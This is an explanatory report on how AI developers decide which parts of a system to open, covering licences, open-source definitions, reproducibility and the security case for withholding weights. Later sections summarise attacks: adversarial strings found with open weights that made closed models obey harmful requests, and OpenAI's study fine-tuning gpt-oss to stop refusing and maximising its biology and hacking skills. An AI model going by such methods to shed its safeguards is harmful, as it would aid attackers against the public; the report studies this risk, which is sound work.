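# Which parts of AI systems should be open-sourced, and how the choice is made

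## The parts of an AI system and what opening each one allows

The AI system behind a chatbot or a coding assistant includes the text its developer trained it on, the code that did the training, the numbers the training produced, and a good deal of ordinary software around them. The developer decides which of these parts to publish and can keep back the rest. The makers of two "open" systems may therefore have published quite different things, though public debate tends to treat the choice as simply "open" or "closed".

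Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a current example of a model with downloadable weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it turns an input into an output; this model has 2.8 trillion. Raschka estimates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that it led all downloadable models on December 3, 2026, and was about three months behind the best closed ones. Moonshot first offered the model through its own apps and programming interface in late October, and promised the full weights by November 4 in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. It then released them, as promised, on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, also includes a description of the model, instructions for running it with freely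 available tools, and a licence specific to this model.

Moonshot kept the rest. It describes the training in outline, saying it took an earlier model, Kimi K3, and gave it much more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) across hundreds of fields of work. But *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard (Lambert, 2026), lists the Kimi models under open weights, separate from the smaller group whose makers also release the training data and code. Without the data, outsiders can't fully check at least one of Moonshot's own statements, that it cut hacking data before releasing the weights, as reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Anyone with enough hardware can test how well the model hacks, but nobody outside Moonshot can see what data the company removed or how much it left in.

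An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, whatever else its maker publishes. The term "open-source AI" is more demanding. It means that the maker publishes enough parts of the system, on free enough terms, that anyone may use, study, modify and share it. People disagree about how many parts that takes. Marketing language blurs the distinction. For example, Amazon (2026) described its Ergo model, which came out on December 1, as "fully open-weights", which only commits the company to releasing the weights.

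### From raw data to finished product

Work on a model starts with data, often very large snapshots of the web. Processing code removes duplicates, filters out poor material and cuts the text into the short pieces, called tokens, that a model handles. The architecture specifies the model's layers and how they connect. Training code runs the data through the architecture and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts the data well. The developer saves copies of the partly trained weights, called checkpoints, and the last copy is the pre-trained model.

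That model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a better one, using sample dialogues, comparisons in which people pick the better of two answers, and tasks with a reward for success. Inference code then runs the finished model for users, evaluations measure it, and documentation describes it. The company also writes a system prompt, a standing set of instructions added to whatever the user types, and sets up filters that inspect inputs and outputs. It may also publish rules on how it wants the model to behave. A model that acts as well as answers needs agent software, which gives it tools, memory and permission to act.

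*Technical Readout* (Marda, 2024) covers most of these parts and describes what opening each would let people do. It came out of the Columbia Convening, a meeting of more than 40 specialists that Mozilla and Columbia University held in February 2024. This report adds behaviour rules and agent software to Marda's list.

| Part | What a holder can do that an outsider cannot |
|---|---|
| Training data | Search it for private, biased or hateful material; check whether test questions leaked into it; train another model on it |
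| Data-processing code | See what the developer filtered out; repeat the cleaning on other data |
| Training code | Retrain on different data; test how a training choice changes the result, for instance how much the model memorises |
| Architecture | Make sense of the weights, which are otherwise numbers without an assembly plan; compare the design's efficiency with others |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Find the point in training at which an ability or a fault appears |
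| Final weights | Run the model privately on one's own machines; fine-tune it; examine its internals; keep a version that never changes |
| Post-training data | See which answers the developer rewarded, and so where the model's refusals and manner come from |
| Inference code | Serve the model more cheaply or on other hardware; build it into other products |
| Evaluations | Rerun the tests, find faulty questions and compare rival models on equal terms |
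| Documentation | Learn the intended uses, the known limits and the origin of the data without having to guess |
| System prompt | Separate what the company instructed from what the model learned; improve the instructions |
| Published behaviour rules | Tell a fault from a policy, by comparing answers with what the company says it wants |
| Safety filters | Look for gaps and report them, or exploit them; put the same filter around another model |
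| Agent software | See and change what the model may touch; record its actions; swap in a different model |

Marda lists benefits and warns that the list does not imply an absence of risk. Some benefits arise only when several parts are open together. To reproduce a result, for example, a researcher may need the code, the data and the weights. Marda also reports from the meeting that data can be expensive to acquire and legally sensitive to share, so datasets are not always kept closed by choice.

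Few people ask for evaluations to be opened, but opening them lets outsiders check a developer's claims. Amazon reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo by 77.9 to 74.2 on DeepSWE, a public coding test, but that Ergo won by 65.4 to 58.6 on an internal Amazon test of software engineering. Outsiders can rerun DeepSWE, but they have to take Amazon's word for the internal result. Amazon defends its method by arguing that tasks kept out of training give the most objective measure of a model. A published test can easily end up in the next model's training data.

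### Why there is no single "source code"

The word "open" comes from software, which has a simpler structure than an AI system. A programmer writes source code, and a compiler turns it into a file that a machine can run. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma note in *Unbundling AI Openness* that commercial vendors sold the runnable file and hid the code, and that copyright law gave them this control by default. Openness in software was therefore measured on a single scale, by how much of the code other people could see and how much they could do with it. Someone who has the source code can read it to learn what the program does, edit it to change that, and rebuild the program from scratch.

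Rebuilding a trained model requires different parts from changing it. Rebuilding it takes the data, the training code and computing power on a scale that few have. Changing it takes the weights, because further training starts from them and can be done without the original data. Understanding the model by reading it is hard whichever parts one has, because the training code shows how the model learned but not what it learned, and the weights are a very long list of numbers.

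People disagree about which part of an AI system counts as its source. According to the European Open Source AI Index, some consider the source to be at least the code that trained the model, while others think the training data is equally crucial. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024), the fuller proceedings of the Columbia Convening, asks whether the dataset is the source or whether the model itself is the better thing to modify, and does not settle the question. It also gives a case with no parallel in software, in which part of the training data turns out to be fraudulent or a person withdraws consent to its use. A programmer would delete the offending lines and recompile, but there seems to be no trivial way to remove the information from a model without retraining it completely.

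Nobel and colleagues conclude that openness should be rated separately for each part of an AI system, such as its data, code, weights and documentation, rather than on a single scale. This is less convenient than a yes or no answer, but more accurate. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, is as open as a model can be in one part and closed in several others.

### Fine-tuning

Much of the practical value of weights comes from fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. For each example, the person fine-tuning the model measures how far its answer is from the desired one, then adjusts the weights slightly to narrow the gap. This changes the model's behaviour for a small fraction of what the original training cost.

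One popular method, LoRA, cuts the cost further by leaving the original weights unchanged. For example, a block of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA adds to that block the product of two thin tables, one of 4,096 by 8 and one of 8 by 4,096, and trains only the tables. Together they hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as the block itself. The result is a small add-on file that people can share, which Marda counts among the conveniences of open weights.

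Moonshot's release shows what expensive further training can achieve. On the company's internal test of long coding tasks, Kimi K3 scored 55.95% and K3.1 Pro, the same model after much more post-training, scored 61.2%. A hospital can use further training to teach a model its terminology, and someone else can use it to train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

### Access and licence

Having a file and having permission to use it are separate matters. Lambert divides the licences on open-weight models into two groups. Permissive ones, such as MIT (which DeepSeek uses) and Apache 2.0 (Alibaba's Qwen), let anyone use, modify, sell and pass on the model so long as they keep the notice. Custom licences add conditions, and Lambert does not count them as open source:

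- Revenue limits. Companies that sell access to Kimi K3 need a separate agreement with Moonshot above $20 million.
- Branding. Meta's Llama 4 licence requires the words "Built with Llama", and "Llama" in the names of derived models.
- Restrictions on use. Meta attaches an acceptable-use policy to Llama, and Google's terms for its first three generations of Gemma models allowed it to restrict use remotely. Google moved Gemma 4 to Apache 2.0.

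The force of these conditions is uncertain. Lambert remarks that the branding demands have largely not been followed and that courts have not tested much of the rest. A licence restrains a company with lawyers and a reputation far more than it restrains a criminal. Many models also come with no clear terms. *open source ai discovery*, a study whose first findings were presented at a conference in October 2025, found an "unknown" licence on 58% of the models in its sample, against 28% with Apache 2.0 or MIT. If the default of copyright law applies to such a model, someone who downloads it has no evident right to use it.

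A person can also have every permission and still be unable to run the model. The 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro fill about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight. Compressing them to four bits each reduces that to roughly 1.4 terabytes, which is still far too much for a single consumer graphics card, as 问舟 (2026) pointed out in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Running a model of this size requires a server cluster or the money to rent one.

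### What a developer can take back

A company that keeps its model behind an interface can ban an abusive account, patch a filter overnight or switch the model off. It loses that control once it publishes the weights and other people copy them. Deleting the weights from Hugging Face leaves those copies in place, and people can keep modifying and redistributing the model. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) lists this lack of central control among the risks of open models. New licence terms do not affect existing copies either. When the Chinese developer Zhipu attached conditions to GLM-5.3 in August 2026, they did not apply to the copies of GLM-5.2 already in circulation, which it had released under the MIT licence in June.

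A company generally cannot withdraw weights, datasets or code once it has published them, though it can publish a closed part later. Publishing weights is therefore more final than most product decisions. Permanence matters less for a system prompt, which the company can replace the next day.

### From closed to fully open

Irene Solaiman's 2023 paper *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, which Basdevant and colleagues summarise, describes six levels of access. The lowest is the fully closed system, which nobody outside the developer can use. Next come gradual or staged access, for widening groups; hosted access, through the owner's app; access through the cloud or a programming interface, which lets customers build on the model; downloadable access; and the fully open system. Staged access fits this list a little awkwardly because it describes a process more than a fixed level. Moonshot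 used a short version of that process for Kimi K3.1 Pro, hosting the model on its own servers for about twelve days before releasing the weights. Some arrangements fall between levels, as when companies let customers fine-tune a model through an interface without releasing the weights.

Downloadable models have since become a policy subject of their own. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), has a separate section on open-weight models in its chapter on managing risk. The report is part of a series that governments began after their 2023 summit at Bletchley Park.

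A ladder of this kind ranks models, but the Columbia Convening's main contribution was to stress that a model is only part of what people use. Basdevant and colleagues note that a developer making a chatbot may add content moderation, a user interface and logging to the model, and that each of these can be open or closed. A company can build a product on an open-weight model and keep its prompt and filters secret, or keep the weights secret and publish the prompt and behaviour rules. Basdevant and colleagues also conclude that safety is a property of the system more than of the model, because a model lacks the context to judge whether a request is a misuse. Someone who downloads a model gets any safeguards trained into the weights, but not the account checks and external filters that its maker may run on its own servers.

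Most prominent "open" releases are one level below the most open. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes an August audit of sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the data recipe, the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. The Initiative, which approves open-source software licences, notes in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report carry a licence it approves, though that does not make them open-source AI.

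The sixteen releases were picked for their prominence, and some models outside that group are fully open. Mozilla praises a Swiss public consortium that released a national model with its weights, data and training code. Lambert lists others, including Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI and Hugging Face's SmolLM2, and places Nvidia's Nemotron models in between, with much but not all of their data public. Complete openness is therefore feasible but rare among the best-known models, and Smith and colleagues note that fully open projects typically get less attention and use than the large corporate ones.

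Developers and governments decide which parts to open on four grounds. The technical ground is what other people need to check, repair or build on the work. Security is a reason to withhold a part that would give attackers a lasting advantage, and also a reason to publish one that would help defenders find faults and protect themselves. A company benefits commercially from giving away what makes its other products more valuable and keeping what it sells. The democratic ground concerns who has the power to inspect these systems, to run them without permission, and to decide what they will and will not do.

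## Choosing on technical grounds

The technical rule for deciding what to publish is to release whatever others need in order to use, study, modify and share the system. A release that leaves out anything they need is incomplete, however useful the rest may be. The free software movement developed this rule for ordinary programs. People disagree about how it applies to AI, mainly because of the training data.

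### From four freedoms to a list of parts

The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* gives the movement's definition of a free program as one whose users have four freedoms: to run it for any purpose, to study and change it, to pass on copies, and to pass on changed versions. Users need only permission to run and copy a program, but to study and change it they also need its source code.

Under this definition, source code is the form of a program that its developers prefer to work in when changing it. A company that publishes deliberately scrambled code has therefore not published source code, even if the code runs. Publishing source code means giving outsiders the same form of the program that its developers use. Because the definition doesn't specify a type of file, people can also apply it to technology that nobody had in mind when the movement wrote it.

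An AI developer can change a model by fine-tuning its weights or, for deeper changes such as removing a bad source of data, by retraining it from the data and code. Outsiders who have only the weights can only fine-tune, so they must build on earlier choices that they cannot examine or undo. If the developer goes bankrupt or loses interest, outsiders can keep running the old model but cannot build a successor in the same way. In its strongest form, the technical argument is therefore that developers should publish the weights, data and code.

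### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative turned this reasoning into version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024, after two years of consultation. The definition restates the four freedoms and then lists what counts as the preferred form for changing a machine-learning system:

- Code: the complete source code used to train and run the system, under a licence the Initiative approves. This includes the code that processed and filtered the data, the training settings, the tests and the architecture.
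- Parameters: the weights and other configuration settings, under terms the Initiative approves. Checkpoints from the middle of training are an example of what a developer might include here.
- Data information: enough detail about the training data for "a skilled person" to build "a substantially equivalent system". The developer must describe all the data, including any it cannot share, and explain where it came from and how people selected, labelled and filtered it. It must also list the data that is publicly available or obtainable from third parties, even for a fee, and where to get it.

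Weights described on their own as "open source" must meet the same requirements. They must come with the code that produced them and information about the data used, which is why Kimi K3 does not qualify. The definition requires a "licence" for the code but "terms" for the weights, because the law has not settled whether weights can be copyrighted.

Volunteers tested the definition on real models while the Open Source Initiative was drafting it. The Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* reports that Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required parts, had incompatible legal terms, or both. BLOOM, Starcoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different legal terms. The Initiative treats these results as part of the drafting and does not certify models.

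### A description in place of the data

The requirement for data information has caused most of the argument, because it accepts a description of the data where many people expected the data itself. In an early draft, 0.0.8, the Open Source Initiative had already listed the training datasets as optional but welcome.

The Initiative's published answers divide training data into four classes according to what the law allows. Developers must share open data, which anyone may copy and pass on. They must say where to find public data, which others can inspect while it stays online, and where to get data that others can obtain or buy. They must describe data they cannot share, such as patient records, well enough for another hospital to build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. The definition itself is looser about open data, since it requires only a list of what is publicly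 available and where to find it. A list is a weaker guarantee than a copy because links can stop working, as the Initiative acknowledges.

The Initiative's main reason for accepting a description of the data is legal. A law may let developers train on data but not share it. All Things Open gives the example of the European Union's exceptions for text and data mining, which allow training on copyrighted material but not redistribution. A work can also be in the public domain in one country and under copyright in another. If the definition required all the data, the Initiative argues, open-source AI would shrink to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data, while closed competitors kept training on everything else.

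The Initiative also argues that people who modify a trained model do not always start from its data. The volunteer groups that analysed AI systems during the drafting judged the training and data-processing code more important for modification than the data. OSPO Alliance (2025), a group for open-source offices in companies and public bodies, reports the complaint that even the code requirement is too strict, since people have built thousands of Llama variants without Meta's training code.

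Other critics think the Initiative conceded too much. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, Kühn (2024) objects that the definition does not ensure the public can reproduce the process that built a system. Kühn, who writes for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a free-software charity, blames the Initiative's decision to write a definition that some existing system could meet. In Kühn's view, this gave too much influence to those who would profit from calling their systems open source. The Initiative published its software definition in 1999, at least twelve years after industry had widely adopted free programs, whereas in 2024 it had only a few language models to generalise from.

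Kühn is less sure about the remedy. Kühn considers public, freely licensed training data the ideal, but does not know whether it is the only acceptable arrangement and expects a good answer to take at least a decade. In the meantime, Kühn wanted the Initiative to publish its text as recommendations.

Debian, the volunteer-run operating system whose guidelines were the basis for much of the 1999 definition, had a similar argument in 2025. A proposal in Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) would have rejected models released without their original training data or program, but its proposer withdrew it. *Draft* (2025), a counter-proposal on Debian's mailing list, treated the information about the data as the real source code and the data itself as an intermediate product, like the temporary files a compiler writes while building a program.

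The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for the four freedoms, is stricter about the label than the Initiative but allows for exceptions in practice. Its preliminary position, published in *Free Software Supporter* (2024), is that training data and the related scripts should respect the same freedoms as software. In slides from 2025, it adds that users should be able to retrain a model from scratch as well as train it further. According to a statement quoted by a participant in the forum thread *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, the Foundation would call an application trained on personal medical data nonfree, but using it "could be ethically excusable". So a hospital that described its patient data in detail and published everything else could call its model open source under the Initiative's definition, but not free under the Foundation's.

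Much of the dispute depends on what one wants to do with the model. The Llama variants show that weights are often enough for adapting a model, but they are not enough for finding out how it learned what it knows. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) gives, as its main example of the benefits of open-source AI, a study in which researchers added new information to Olmo's training data and watched the model memorise or forget it. That study relied on the full dataset and saved checkpoints, and the definition strictly requires neither. A developer could satisfy the definition with a good description of private data, and nobody outside could repeat the experiment on its model. The critics therefore seem to be right about the freedom to study, even if the Initiative is right about the law.

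### Grading a release

A definition with one cut-off gives no credit for a release that falls just short. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) offers a graded alternative. It separates completeness, which is how many of the parts a developer has released, from openness, which is whether the licence on each part lets people use, change and share it freely. People use "open" both for a company that publishes only its weights, under a free licence, and for one that publishes nearly everything under a restrictive licence.

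The framework covers 16 or 17 components, depending on the source. They include datasets, the code for each stage of the work, the architecture, the weights, evaluation results, and documents such as model cards and research papers. Each needs a licence suited to its type. White and colleagues point out that software licences fit the architecture, which is code, but not the weights, which are data. The framework sorts releases into three classes, each including everything in the class below it.

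| Class | What the developer must release |
|---|---|
| III, Open Model | The architecture, the final weights and basic documentation |
| II, Open Tooling | All of Class III, plus the code used to train, test and run the model |
| I, Open Science | All of Class II, plus the training datasets, intermediate checkpoints and log files |

Two older models show how much the licence matters. White and colleagues classify GPT-J, from the research group EleutherAI, as open because it carries the Apache 2.0 licence. They classify BLOOM, from the BigScience research project, as "source-available" because its licence restricts what people may do with it. Solaiman's scale of access had placed both among the open models. Kimi K3 would do worse than either under White and colleagues' classification. Without its training code it could be no higher than Class III, and its $20 million revenue clause would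 also make it source-available.

### A threshold or a scale

A grade is more informative than a pass or fail, but some decisions need a yes or no. For instance, a law that exempts open models has to specify which models qualify. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, a UN-backed body that keeps a register of open technology for development, has struggled with this choice since 2023.

Gimpel's *Community of Practice Recommendations for Assessing AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* sets out the conclusions of the more than 50 specialists who first advised on the register. The group considered a tiered scheme but preferred a yes-or-no test, because the register either lists a product or does not, and its purpose is practical reuse more than open science. In August 2024 the group recommended asking whether a model release conforms to the Open Source Initiative's definition. It asked developers to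 release as much training data as possible but did not require all of it. A developer that could not release everything might offer an open subset, a sample, synthetic data modelled on the original, or instructions for controlled access. Some members worried that accepting these alternatives wasted a chance to press for open data.

The Alliance then adopted a stricter rule than its advisers had proposed. In *AI systems as digital public goods*, Mirón Torres (2025) explains that all data used to train, validate and test a system must now be open, which corresponds to Class I of the Model Openness Framework. Mirón Torres acknowledges that this is a high bar. According to Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, the register held 241 digital public goods at the start of 2026, but the Alliance had not formally recognised any AI systems.

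Stinckwich and colleagues, in a United Nations University report for the Asian Development Bank, recommend a graded approach. They would use the Model Openness Framework as a shared vocabulary for describing releases, but would not require a release to reach any particular class. For sensitive data, they propose arrangements such as data trusts, in which an institution controls access and is accountable for misuse. Gimpel and Mirón Torres (2026), replying for the Alliance in *Navigating Alignment in AI Systems as DPGs*, argue that the threshold should stay for now. They concede that it excludes some useful systems trained on sensitive data, and the Alliance is reviewing the data requirement.

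The lack of recognised AI systems is weak evidence that the threshold is too high to be useful, because the Alliance also tests for relevance to development goals and protection against harm, and had been accepting AI systems for less than a year. A scale, however, lets a company advertise a system in the lowest class as open. Institutions could get the benefits of both a threshold and a scale by describing every component on a common scale and each setting their own pass mark. The Alliance already does something similar, using the framework's components to structure its test.

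### Rebuilding a model exactly

Even a Class I release may not let outsiders confirm that the published recipe made the published model. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, compares AI models with software, where a build is reproducible if anyone using the same source code and tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Debian and other projects have worked for years to make their builds reproducible. Inspecting source code may not reveal that someone tampered with the machine that compiled it, but with a reproducible build, a sceptic can compile the program again and compare the two files.

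Training a large model is rarely exactly repeatable. The final weights depend on the data, code and settings, but also on the random numbers drawn during training, the software versions and the type of chip. Rounding is part of the reason. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts from the left, 1.00 plus 0.004 rounds back to 1.00, and adding the last number changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Graphics chips split long sums among many processors, and the order of addition can vary from run to run. Training involves a huge number of these sums, each affecting later ones, so two honest runs of the same recipe can end with different weights.

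If rebuilt weights differ from the published ones, an outsider cannot easily tell whether rounding or undisclosed training data caused the difference. An attacker might also have slipped harmful examples into the training data, and nobody can find their effects just by reading a trillion weights.

Hatta proposes seven requirements for closing this gap. Developers would publish the exact training data, since a description of it isn't enough to reproduce identical weights. They would make training repeatable, or state how much variation they allow and how to test for it. They would also record the hardware and software they used. Independent bodies would rerun the work and publish the results, and the requirements would have to be affordable to meet. The other two requirements apply to future systems that modify themselves, which would need a signed log of every modification and would have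 to remain reproducible after each one. Hatta presents this last condition as a research goal because no existing design clearly meets it.

Some evidence suggests that exact repetition is possible. Hatta cites 2022 work by Chen and colleagues that reproduced seven deep-learning models exactly. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab got identical outputs from 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B, a small language model, with a slowdown that Hatta puts at about 61.5%. The SGLang team later reduced the slowdown to about 34% and helped extend the method to reinforcement learning. But Thinking Machines was running a finished model, which is far easier than repeating its whole training.

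Hatta accepts that requiring a full rebuild of a trillion-weight model makes little sense at 2026 prices, and suggests starting with small models and letting outsiders rebuild only parts of a training run. For example, an auditor could repeat the training between two saved checkpoints and compare the result with the second one.

Someone who wants to adapt a model doesn't need to rebuild it exactly, and the Initiative's definition requires only enough information to build a substantially equivalent system. The Initiative notes that its older software definition never required reproducible builds either. It also argues that data should not be treated as source code, partly because training runs are difficult to repeat. Hatta concludes from the same difficulty that developers should work to remove it.

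### What the rule leaves out

A developer can use the technical rule to determine what a complete release contains, but not whether that release would be safe or lawful, or whether anyone could afford to make full use of it. Publishing all the data may break copyright or privacy law. Stinckwich and colleagues put the cost of training one large language model at $300 million to $400 million, so few people could use the complete recipe for one even if they had it. The rule also excludes licences that forbid harmful uses, because the freedom to run a system covers every purpose.

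Defenders of the rule reply that other institutions should handle these problems. The Initiative says its definition does not stop anyone from developing AI responsibly, and leaves safety requirements to a separate discussion that includes government regulation. The GNU Project treats export controls similarly. A free licence must not make obeying them a condition of use, but the law still applies to anyone who distributes the program.

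They also doubt that licence restrictions would prevent much harm. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* reports the Foundation's complaint that such licences do not require what users need to control their own computing, such as the complete training inputs. The Digital Public Goods Alliance's advisers rejected the same licences even though the Alliance requires its goods to do no harm. They thought the restrictions were unenforceable, and some feared that developers would rely on them instead of doing proper safety work.

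On cost, defenders can point out that the GNU Project intends the freedoms for users collectively as well as individually. Most people never read the source code of the programs they use, but they benefit when someone else does. Similarly, one well-funded laboratory could retrain or audit a model for many people who could not do so themselves.

This is a good defence of the rule as a definition, because people would learn less from the term "open source" about what they were getting if it also had to mean safe and affordable. The defence is less helpful to a developer deciding whether to publish, because regulators may not have acted by then and the developer cannot recall the weights after publishing them.

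## Choosing on security grounds to withhold

The main security argument for withholding weights is that their release cannot be undone. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, most of them from universities and policy institutes, set out the security case at length in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They accepted that openness had so far brought large net benefits in software and in most AI development, but argued that some models likely to appear in the near future would be exceptions.

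### The argument step by step

Some capabilities could do grave harm, such as the ability to help a person with no scientific training make a known biological weapon, or to help attackers shut down a power grid. Seger and colleagues thought the models of 2023 had arguably not reached that level. Bengio and colleagues report, however, that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

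Publishing the weights gives such a capability to anyone who wants it, because running a trained model costs far less than training one. Seger and colleagues estimate that the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, and costs between 0.2 and 6 cents to run on a 750-word prompt. An attacker may need only a few good answers, for instance to find one critical flaw in the software behind a public service.

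The developer also can't see what people do with their copies. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model through its interface can inspect the examples they upload, but it can't inspect the examples someone uses to fine-tune downloaded weights on a private machine.

The developer also cannot make people replace their copies with a corrected version. Users of ordinary software have a reason to install a security update, because the flaw could hurt them, but a safety update to a model often removes an ability, so users who want that ability have a reason to keep the old version. Open weights can also help people attack closed models. Seger and colleagues cite researchers who used open weights to find strings of characters that also made GPT-4, Bard and Claude obey harmful requests.

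The security case for withholding is weaker when a release helps defenders more than attackers, as it often does with software. Seger and colleagues, drawing on an earlier analysis by Shevlane and Dafoe, explain why AI may differ. Attackers can often find software flaws without help, and programmers can usually write a complete fix and distribute it automatically. Faults in an AI model take longer to understand, and the fixes tend to be partial. They conclude that openness favours attackers more in AI than in software, but only tentatively, because the balance varies with the model, its use and the parts released.

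### What waiting is worth

A developer who withholds a model can still publish it later, but publication cannot be undone. Keeping that choice open can be worth more than the benefits lost through delay.

In an example with invented numbers, a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its new model could help cause a disaster, and that publishing a model that could do so would cause 1,000 units of harm. Publishing the weights now would bring 60 units of benefit. Publishing them in a year would bring only 40, because people would lose a year's use. The developer can spend the year testing the model, and will never publish it if the tests reveal the danger.

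| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 60 − 5% × 1,000 | 10 |
| Wait; the tests always detect the danger | 95% × 40 | 38 |
| Wait; the tests detect it 60% of the time | 95% × 40 + 2% × (40 − 1,000) | 18.8 |
| Wait, learn nothing and publish | 40 − 5% × 1,000 | −10 |

Testing before publishing is better than publishing now, even though publishing now has a positive expected value and the tests miss the danger 40% of the time. A developer that asked only whether the benefits exceeded the risks would therefore publish too early. But waiting helps only if the developer learns something or the world becomes better defended in the meantime. Waiting a year without testing is worse than publishing at once.

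The result also depends on the chance of disaster. If that chance is 1% instead of 5%, publishing now is worth 50 and waiting with perfect tests is worth 39.6. The two are equal at about 2%. The argument therefore applies to models that could plausibly do extreme harm, and gives little reason to hold back ordinary ones. Seger and colleagues similarly limit their recommendation to some highly capable models, which they say will be too risky to open "at least initially" but may become safe to open as defences improve.

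A developer that delays open-sourcing a model can still provide some of the benefits in the meantime. It can host the model for the public and give selected researchers and auditors deeper access under conditions, an arrangement known as structured access. Seger and colleagues recommend this, along with paying outsiders who report safety problems, but they admit that these alternatives have shortcomings of their own.

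### Which parts to keep back

The argument applies most strongly to weights, because anyone who has them can use the dangerous ability immediately, without doing the expensive training.

Developers may also withhold dangerous training data. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) warn that training the model further on the removed documents might make it more capable. Publishing those documents as a collection would save an attacker the work of finding them. The same reasoning applies to detailed instructions for bringing out a dangerous skill in a model. Wallace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, deliberately made gpt-oss more dangerous for their study, but they described the procedure only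 in outline and did not release the resulting weights.

Hazardous test questions are easier to overlook. A test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon needs difficult questions and expert answers. The answers may help an attacker, and the whole set could serve as training material.

The security argument for withholding does not apply to documentation or most code. Documentation can describe hazardous data in general terms without sharing it. Seger and colleagues point out that other developers can easily write inference code, or have a chatbot write it, so withholding it hardly slows anyone down. Training code without weights is useful mainly to those who can afford a training run, which in 2023 meant large technology companies, governments and well-funded start-ups. As training costs fall, more developers can afford one. Seger and colleagues cite estimates that training GPT-3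 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that by September 2022 an equally powerful model could theoretically be trained for $450,000.

### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI first acted on this kind of reasoning with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights trained on 8 million web pages. In *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019), the company said it was worried that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It withheld the model's weights, dataset and training code, and released a technical paper, a much smaller model and the code for generating text from it. Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, co-wrote the announcement.

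In May, OpenAI released a version with 345 million weights and adopted what it called staged release, in which a developer publishes a family of models gradually and assesses the effects after each step. It shared the two largest versions with partners in AI and security research. It also published about 250,000 samples of text from each version, so that other researchers who didn't have the larger models could work on detecting such text. In August, it released a version with 774 million weights. OpenAI still planned to publish the largest version, but said that misuse or a partner's findings could change that plan.

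Neither did, and in November OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model. Its partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate how credible the generated text was. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public, so releasing it seemed to add little risk. Partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, but OpenAI had found no strong evidence of actual misuse.

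This outcome may mean that the danger was never serious, or that nine months were too short for misuse to appear. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended the process as practice for higher-stakes decisions, since the field had no historical examples to learn from.

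Staged release also requires the developer to secure the unreleased weights. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights. According to Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release began.

In 2023, Seger and colleagues asked developers to assess both what a model did when released and what it could do after someone fine-tuned it for harm. They also wanted governments to enforce these assessments where the stakes were high enough, because some developers might not do them voluntarily.

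### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues carried out the kind of assessment that Seger and colleagues had recommended. Other developers had estimated the risk of an open-weight model by counting how often it refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues considered this inadequate because an attacker can train the model to stop refusing, so they attacked the model themselves before its release.

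"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" considers a skilled team with good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. In one experiment, OpenAI researchers trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. The researchers then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

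Wallace and colleagues compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model, and three leading open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

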